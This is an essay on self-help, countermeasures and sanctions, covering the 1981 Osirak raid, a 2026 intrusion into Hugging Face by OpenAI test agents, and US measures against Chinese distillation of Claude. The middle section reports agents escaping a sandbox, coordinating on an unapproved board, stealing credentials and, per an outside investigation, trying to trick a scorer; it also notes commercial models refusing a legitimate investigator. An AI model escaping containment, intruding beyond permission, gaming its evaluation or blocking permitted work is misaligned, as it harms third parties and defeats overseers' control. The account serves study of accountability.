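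Yehuda Blum, Israel's representative, answered that Iraq's purchases made little sense for a peaceful programme. Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel although France had offered a safer kind. It was also stockpiling uranium before it had any power reactors, despite its large oil reserves. The inspectors came only three or four times a year, gave notice and could look only at what Iraq had declared. Blum cited three French scientists who calculated that Iraq already had enough enriched uranium for two bombs.

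Much of this evidence gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it concerned what Iraq could do and might intend. Before attacking Israel, Iraq would still have had to divert the material without being caught, build a weapon and decide to use it. Blum tried to tie the evidence more closely to an attack by pointing out that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and had refused even to sign an armistice.

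According to United Nations records, Israel had described the raid at an earlier meeting as self-defence "well within the meaning of Article 51". When other delegates brought up the *Caroline* affair, Blum replied that it took place 108 years before Hiroshima. He argued that a small country might not survive a first nuclear strike, so a rule that made it wait for one would destroy its right to defend itself. He could quote eminent lawyers in support, including Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that the Charter should not force a defender to let its assailant deliver the first and perhaps fatal blow.

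Israel's government also argued that it had to act at once, because the reactor would start operating within months and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On this reasoning, a state may use force when its last good chance to prevent an attack is about to pass, even if the attack itself is not imminent. This standard is attractive when the weapon could destroy a country. But the last good chance may come years before an attack, when the evidence is weakest, and a state that fears its rival can always find some later stage at which prevention would be harder. Waldock's remark does not settle the matter, since it refers to an assailant who is ready to strike.

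### Resolution 487

All 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. They condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter", called on Israel not to repeat it and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. They also asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The resolution imposed no sanctions and set no amount or deadline for the redress.

The United States voted in favour although Israel was its ally. Its representative, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted diplomatic means. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have believed the raid was defensive, and made clear that the United States would not accept an "unfairly punitive" resolution. On this view, Israel's sincerity was a reason for leniency but did not make the raid lawful, much as the Commission later treated mistaken countermeasures.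 Ireland's statement, also in the records of the UN Security Council, added that it was deeply worrying that Israel claimed a right to act in the same way in future.

The Council is a group of governments with their own interests, not a court, and five of its members can veto any resolution. The International Law Commission does not treat it as a body whose proceedings require a state to suspend countermeasures. Still, a unanimous vote that includes the accused state's closest ally is better evidence of what the law requires than a vote that splits along existing alliances.

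### Whether the strike slowed Iraq down

Defenders of the raid say that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the job easier.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newly available Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and reached a more mixed conclusion. Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, but its leaders had not committed to a weapons programme. After it, they started one in secret. The raid did block the plutonium route, leaving Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. The new programme was badly run, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to a nuclear weapon.

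Saddam Hussein might have ordered a bomb even if the reactor had survived, perhaps after the war with Iran turned against him. But Braut-Hegghammer's account weakens the claim that the raid was necessary, because it suggests that the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor under inspection with a hidden programme that inspectors did not find until after the Gulf War. The account cannot show that Israeli leaders were unreasonable in 1981, since they did not have the Iraqi sources.

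Since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iran and have again claimed self-defence. The strikes matter for the rule because the United States condemned the Osirak raid and can now veto any Security Council resolution that condemns its own use of force. Repeated strikes do not change the Charter unless other states accept the justification as law, and many have called the strikes unlawful.

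### What separates the two cases

Israel never claimed that the raid was a countermeasure. Comparing it with the conditions for one shows why it had to rely on self-defence:

| Condition | Air services, 1978 | Osirak, 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier wrong by the target | The tribunal found that France had no right to stop the flights | Inspectors had found no breach of Iraq's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
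| No force | The United States threatened to ground civilian flights | Israel bombed the site |
| Demand and offer to settle | The United States offered binding arbitration before its first order | Israel gave no warning of the raid |
| Reversible | Air France could have resumed its flights | The raid destroyed the reactor and killed people |
| Ends with compliance | The ban would have lasted only while France excluded Pan Am | Nothing that Iraq did afterwards could have ended the harm |

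The 1978 action was approved and the 1981 action condemned mostly because only the second used force. The lack of a prior judgment cannot explain the difference, since in both cases the ruling came after the state had acted. A state may use a peaceful countermeasure against a wrong that is already complete, without showing that anything worse is about to happen. To use force, it must show that it is stopping an armed attack, so its case depends on whether that attack is imminent.

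A later ruling can achieve more if the action it judges can be reversed. If the tribunal had sided with France after a few weeks without flights to Los Angeles, the United States could have restored the flights and paid for the lost fares. The raid on Osirak made even the facts harder to investigate. Inspectors who went to Tuwaitha that month could not approach the damaged fuel store because they suspected it contained unexploded bombs.

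A measure can be unlawful even if it involves no force. The International Law Commission's commentary discusses a dispute in which Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint project to build dams on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded, without using force, by diverting the river on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure. It was disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair part of the water. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was also unlawful for being irreversible.

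## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what a company may do to another whose AI harms it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The running example of A and B follows these events closely, except that A and B are in different countries. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so they had a common judge in the US courts. But courts are slow, and for a week after the attack Hugging Face did not know whom to sue.

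### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI, the tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They entered Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

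Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

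The two companies learned what had happened in stages:

| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Starts the tests, and agents begin using the message board | |
| 11–13 | Does not notice that its agents are attacking another company | Detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out |
| 16 | | Discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
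| 19 | Receives an alert about its own systems and starts investigating | |
| 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the attack |
| 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI machine during its own investigation. That was a clue but not proof, since an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI too. In its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the agents. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. If Hugging Face had punished a suspect that day, Nozick's objection to unreliable punishers would have fully applied.

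Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI, the company that caused the harm. Wijk and colleagues provide a partial check. They worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days and read unredacted transcripts, but they did not verify OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they point out. Their report is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but a court could go further by compelling OpenAI to produce documents and letting Hugging Face question its staff. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it expects could take weeks or months.

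### Defence and disclosure

Hugging Face closed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did this on its own network before it knew who was responsible, and it did not need a judge's permission.

Hugging Face's ability to defend itself depended partly on its suppliers. To reconstruct the attack, it had to feed more than 17,000 recorded events to a language model. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. If developers jointly refuse to serve a rival, that rival may therefore find it harder to protect itself.

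A company also does not need a judge's permission to publish the facts, but a court can review what it publishes. If Hugging Face had named OpenAI based on one machine name and been wrong, OpenAI could have sued for defamation. Hugging Face described the attack without naming a suspect, told its users how to protect themselves and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face was conciliatory after OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". On Child's theory, other developers could not punish OpenAI if Hugging Face preferred to settle, but on Locke's they could. Delangue's remark does not rule out that OpenAI was careless.

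### One company's refusal to deal

Hugging Face could also have closed OpenAI's account. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may generally choose whom to deal with, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), the Court upheld damages against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and could not give a convincing business reason. A refusal to deal can also break a contract. Outside these limits, a supplier can refuse a customer without proving that the customer has done wrong.

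OpenAI used this freedom itself that summer. On 14 August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI. SpaceX already owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed.

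OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models.

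OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs.

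OpenAI cited past breaches as evidence of what SpaceX might do next, although its complaints about them make the cutoff look like punishment. It dropped the planned cutoff once it had new protections, so in practice the plan worked as an inducement. Commercial motives may also have mattered. IDC (2026), a market research firm, judged that the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protections, rather than the price, changed OpenAI's mind.

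The threat was also milder than it sounds. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI served 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, and Engadget reports that Anthropic promised to keep supplying the tool. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. European law would have given them little help, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

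### Refusal by agreement

If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to cut Cursor off together, American law would have treated them very differently. The leading case concerns a boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress and textile makers. In the 1930s designers had little legal protection against manufacturers who copied their work and sold it more cheaply, so the Guild refused to supply shops that sold copies. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, over half of them only because they would otherwise lose their supplies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, heard appeals and fined members who broke the boycott.

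The Guild's procedures were more careful than those of most private punishers. Its tribunals examined evidence under a rule announced beforehand and allowed a second hearing. The Supreme Court still condemned the scheme unanimously in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), calling the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts for punishing offenders. The Guild argued that copying was wrongful, but the Court answered that competitors could not combine to suppress it by boycott even if every state treated it as a civil wrong. This comes close to Kant's view that a correct verdict does not give private parties authority to impose it on others. The Court, however, was concerned with competition, since Guild members stood to gain whenever their tribunals ruled against a cheaper rival.

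*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a group that did have some public authority. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas who did not belong to the Exchange, relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect him. It gave him no warning and refused his repeated requests for an explanation. The Supreme Court said disconnecting him would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Congress had given the Exchange the task of policing its members, and that task could justify some exclusions, but not one made without notice, reasons and a chance to reply. The Court did not need to decide whether Silver had done anything wrong.

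The Court later limited what people could infer from *Silver* in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled an office supplier without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal. It said judges should condemn such an exclusion without a detailed inquiry only if the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. A group of leading AI developers could easily meet that condition, especially if cloud providers joined it.

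If ten developers agreed to cut A off only when at least four of them voted for it, an innocent A would be better protected than if each developer decided separately, as the earlier figures showed. Yet such an agreement is more likely to violate antitrust law, which protects competition, than separate decisions, which are usually legal. Competitors acting together can exclude a rival from the market whether or not it is guilty, and they have a motive to find it guilty because they could profit from its exclusion. Antitrust law guards against this danger, which the earlier figures leave out, but it also discourages a useful check on error.

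The developers could reply that they are protecting the public, whereas the Guild was protecting its prices. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to let competitors decide that competition itself was bad for safety. A boycott of one unsafe company need not rest on that claim, since the others would go on competing. But the developers would still have to show that cutting A off protected safety better than a less restrictive measure, and that they would have treated a less threatening rival the same way.

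They would have several safer ways to cooperate:

- They could share evidence of an attack and each decide separately what to do. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.
- They could let an outside body set safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private standards can benefit everyone if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested companies from controlling the result. In that case steel producers had packed a meeting to keep plastic pipe out of an electrical code.
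- They could act under a statute. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Congress could also give an industry body duties like those of the Exchange, and A would then have a strong claim to notice, reasons and a hearing.

Whichever they chose, the developers would have to decide how much to withhold. A total cutoff could deprive A of the models it needs to investigate its own agents or repair its defences. Withholding only certain tools, such as those for finding software weaknesses, would be easier to defend as a safety measure.

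### Striking back

Hugging Face could not lawfully have broken into OpenAI's systems to stop the agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter or damage someone else's computer without authorisation. The Act exempts lawful work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims. A victim might plead necessity or defence of property, but a court might not extend those defences to hacking.

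Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or study the attacker's methods. The bill would have required them to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgement first. It would not have let them destroy data that belonged to others, and anyone they harmed could still have sued them. Congress did not pass either version.

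Supporters of such laws argue that the police catch few hackers and that victims often see an attack first and understand their own systems best. AI agents strengthen this argument because hundreds of them can work through a weekend before an investigator has found the right person to contact. Better tracing could also make harsh penalties less necessary. In the earlier example, tracing half of intruders instead of a quarter would halve the burden needed to deter them, from $400,000 to $200,000.

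The July attack illustrates the main objection. OpenAI found that its agents had stored files in an account at another company and had relayed some of their activity through a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. A counter-attack on the nearest visible machine could have hit one of these outsiders. Graves's bill tried to prevent such mistakes by restricting intrusions into intermediaries' computers, but this restriction would also have made the bill much less useful against attackers who hide behind intermediaries. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005) that a right to strike back would encourage attackers to pose as someone else, because the victim would then do further damage for them.

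Timing is another difficulty. A strike on 12 July might have counted as defence, but Hugging Face did not yet know where to aim it. It found out a week after shutting the agents out, when a strike would have served mainly to punish OpenAI or prevent a future attack. OpenAI also began containing the agents as soon as it understood what they had done. A reliable emergency contact between the two companies would probably have achieved more than a right to hack back.

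Some members of Congress have proposed reviving an older kind of licence, the letter of marque, which authorised a private ship to capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant these letters. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It would let the president commission private parties to seize people and property abroad that the president decides belong to a criminal enterprise behind cybercrime against the United States. Commissioned parties would have to post a bond. Other bills that year proposed letters of marque against drug cartels.

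Privateers traditionally had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful before they could sell it. Schweikert's bill would revive the commission and the bond without setting up an equivalent court for computers and data. The president, who represents one side, would decide who is guilty. A commission would also make the United States responsible under international law for what its private hackers did, so their raids would have to meet the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence. The country they raided could still prosecute them.

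### Asking a judge first

Companies can already get a court order to disable an attacker's systems. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Microsoft asked a federal judge in Virginia for an order without telling the defendants, because they could have moved the network within hours of a warning. The judge ordered the company that ran the .com registry to disable 277 internet addresses, which cut the operators off from most of the infected machines. Microsoft has since used similar orders against other botnets, including Trickbot in 2020.

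Under the federal rules for such orders, the applicant must show that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard, and explain why it should not have to give notice. It normally provides security to cover the losses of anyone wrongly restrained. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it, and the defendant can ask the court to lift it sooner. The judge makes a provisional finding before the sanction, and the target can contest it afterwards. Companies that run the internet's infrastructure usually carry out the order, so the victim does not have to enter the attacker's computer.

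The procedure can still go wrong, because the judge hears only one side. In most of these cases the defendants are anonymous criminals who never come to court, so nobody tests the applicant's evidence. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a court in Nevada to give it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company. Criminals were using No-IP's service to spread malicious software, though the company itself was a legitimate business that Microsoft could have contacted first. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also disrupted service for legitimate users. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers lost service. Within days Microsoft began returning the domains, and it later acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

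Hugging Face did not need a court order to protect its own servers over that July weekend, and one would have come too late anyway. An order could have helped it preserve evidence at the outside services the agents had used, or shut down accounts there if the owners refused to cooperate. Once OpenAI had identified itself, a court had no reason to exclude it from a hearing. If OpenAI had kept running the agents, Hugging Face could have asked a court to hear both sides and issue an injunction.

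### Who has imposed costs on OpenAI

OpenAI imposed the first significant burden on itself. On 20 July it blocked the test in which the attack began, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Engadget reports that it also slowed the development of Astra, its next flagship model, over cybersecurity concerns. By December developers could use Astra in Grok Build. None of these restrictions is punishment on Hart's definition, which requires someone other than the offender to administer it. OpenAI presented them as containment and chose how long they would last.

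Public bodies have moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during the companies' own tests. On 14 October it sent both companies legally binding demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered past incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

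The Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, including a failure to take reasonable security measures. In most first cases it can seek an order to change those practices, and can seek a fine only if the company breaks the order. Any early outcome is therefore more likely to restrain OpenAI than to punish it. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the investigation also covers METR. The Commission may only need METR's evidence, but other outside investigators may hesitate to examine an incident if doing so draws them into a federal inquiry.

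Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September. Senators can demand documents and hold embarrassing hearings, but the Constitution forbids Congress from passing a law that punishes a named party without a trial. Congress could write rules for future tests and leave any punishment for breaking them to the courts.

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its losses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims claim compensation from those who break it, but its main offences require intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. Victims also cannot use the Act to sue over negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Even then, some courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

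OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence for such a claim by admitting that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. On 27 June, for example, staff traced an alert to unexpected behaviour by agents in the same kind of test and advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen agents organise an attack on this scale before, but that defence will be weaker for any developer whose agents do it again. According to The News International, Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman, takes the stricter view that developers should be liable for harm when agents they have instructed in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

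Ordinary damages would only compensate Hugging Face for its loss. A court could also award punitive damages, which are punishment imposed by a common judge at the victim's request. American states generally reserve them for malice or a conscious disregard of other people's safety. Delangue's statement would make malice hard to argue, so Hugging Face would have to show that someone at OpenAI had understood the danger in June and let the tests continue.

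## United States sanctions against Chinese developers over copied models

OpenAI and Hugging Face could take their dispute to an American court. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has less legal recourse against the Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude. It could sue them in California for breaking its terms of service, but it would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. During 2026 the US government took up the complaint, and Anthropic's refusal to serve certain customers grew into a dispute between the United States and China.

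### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, although the developer never sees how the stronger model works inside. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

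American law doesn't clearly forbid distillation. Copyright protects the work of human authors, so it probably doesn't cover most of what a model writes. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but violating them is a breach of contract, not theft. Trade secret law lets a company study a rival's product to learn how it works, but not obtain secrets by misrepresentation. It is unsettled whether answers that a model gives to any paying customer can be secret. The strongest part of Anthropic's case is the use of false accounts, because that would be wrong even if distillation were lawful.

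A Chinese developer could also challenge Anthropic's standing to complain, because Anthropic learned from other people's work without asking them. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had held that training a model on books could be fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The challenge is a reasonable answer to a complaint about learning from someone else's text, but not to a complaint about lying to get access to it.

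### Closing accounts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three had a right to the service. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, according to Just Security.

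Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies using internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is much better evidence than the single machine name that Hugging Face had in July. But Anthropic described its records and did not publish them, and it competes with the companies it accused.

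Anthropic responded by improving its detection, checking new customers more strictly and passing technical clues to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It also closed accounts, but admitted that new ones replaced them. In September it published a further report, which accused seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives most of the later figures:

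| Developer | Exchanges with Claude reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Among the seven accused |
| Alibaba | Not among the accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not among the accused | Over 3.4 million in June and July |

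The table can't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting such traffic. It does show that closing accounts had not stopped distillation. Anthropic faced the problem Locke described, of injured people who lack the power to enforce their rights.

By the earlier test for punishment, closing these accounts was defence or a refusal to deal, because Anthropic wanted to stop the copying and would have been just as satisfied if the closures had burdened nobody. Mistaken closures can still harm innocent customers. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and criticises it for acting as both judge and jury. According to Xataka, Anthropic also began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones in March without telling users, and withdrew the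 system after a researcher discovered it.

A customer who loses an account knows about it and can protest, but some newer defences are hidden from the customer. In September the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also said developers could move suspects to weaker models without notifying them. A university laboratory that sends Claude thousands of similar questions for honest reasons might then receive worse answers and never learn why. Nobody can review a sanction after the fact if its target doesn't know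 about it, so a developer that secretly degrades answers needs better evidence than one that openly closes an account.

### The case against Moonshot

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to send American technology shares down. The following week Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on X that the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, to develop K3, according to The Indian Express. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand. The United States bars the sale of such chips to Chinese companies (Stan 2026, *White House*).

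Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then warned that covert distillation on an industrial scale could amount to theft of intellectual property. In such cases, he wrote, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

The public evidence supports a broader accusation against Moonshot better than it supports Kratsios's accusation about Fable 5. Anthropic had already linked Moonshot to 3.4 million exchanges, and the September advisory says that Moonshot had used American models to improve its Kimi models since at least mid-2025. But the findings on Moonshot that Help Net Security reports do not mention Fable 5. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up because the model's defences were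 too strong. For Moonshot, Infobae reports about 300,000 requests over ten days, mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

The published material does not prove the central claim about K3. Moonshot may still have used Fable 5, since Anthropic published only selected cases and the government may have evidence it can't reveal without exposing its sources.

Sceptics also object that Fable 5's general release came only about two weeks before K3's. Developers spend months training a model of this size, so K3 is unlikely to be mainly a copy of Fable 5. But Fable 5 could still have contributed at the end of training, when developers refine a nearly finished model on a smaller set of examples. Moonshot could have collected those examples quickly. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. At its average rate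 from May to July, Moonshot could have collected about 3.5 million exchanges in two weeks, slightly more than the total Anthropic reported in February.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes may be real, but a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train it on a rival's answers. The denial is therefore more about how much distillation helped than about whether it happened.

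China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism". It said that the threats of punishment lacked factual or legal grounds, and promised to take all necessary measures if the United States harmed Chinese interests. There is substantial evidence that Moonshot used Claude, so the factual objection is only partly fair. The legal objection is stronger, because neither Kratsios nor Bessent cited a court ruling that distillation is theft.

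The ministry's threat of countermeasures may have meant only retorsion, such as stopping exports that China never promised to supply. The United States could not easily present its own threats as countermeasures in the legal sense, because it had not shown that the Chinese state itself had committed a wrong. The three American agencies claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

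### What a listed company can contest

The Entity List, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names foreign companies and other bodies that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The department will probably refuse to grant one, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. From 2019 the list was central to the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services.

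A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to add to the Entity List. The export regulations require reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not have broken any law. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a mistaken listing in place.

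The company has no right to a hearing before it goes on the list. Afterwards it can ask in writing to be removed, but the committee that chose the sanction also reviews the request. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but this is difficult. In 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had listed over forced labour, which the company denied using.

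Xiaomi, one of the seven developers that Anthropic accused in September, had more success in 2021 when it challenged its place on a separate Defense Department list of companies tied to the Chinese military. That list was subject to ordinary judicial review. A judge found the evidence against Xiaomi too weak and suspended the restrictions, and the department then removed the company from the list. The case suggests that later review can correct a mistake if the reviewer is independent and can examine the evidence.

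The financial sanctions that Bessent mentioned would be a separate measure, which can freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. A law that took effect in January 2023 requires the president to impose sanctions for significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. Under that law, the president would have to decide whether Claude's answers, or the reasoning behind them, count as trade secrets. A court would consider that finding only if someone challenged the sanctions.

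China could not easily get an outside ruling for its companies. In December 2022 it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American chip controls. The United States maintains that the WTO may not review its national security decisions, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

### Listings approved but not published

The committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, before Anthropic made its accusation. An American official had claimed that DeepSeek supported China's military and tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. But the Commerce Department did not publish the listing. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department also held back listings for more than 100 other companies that the committee had flagged as security risks, including the memory chip maker CXMT. According to AsiaOne,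 sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay.

Wrongdoers usually can't escape a fair penalty by pointing out that others got away. Governments may also have good reasons for holding back, such as avoiding the kind of retaliation seen in the feuds that Barrett described. But the reason for holding back affects what a government can claim to be doing. The companies approved for listing had stayed off the list because of the state of trade relations, which no company controls. If the department published the listings when talks broke down, each company would suffer partly because of its government's position in the talks.

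Holding back listings also weakens deterrence, because a company considering smuggling chips will look at how likely the department is to publish a listing, however many the committee approves. Suppliers may also keep selling to a dangerous buyer in good faith because nobody has warned them. One source told Reuters that some of the companies whose listings await publication had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and their American suppliers may not know what these obscure companies do.

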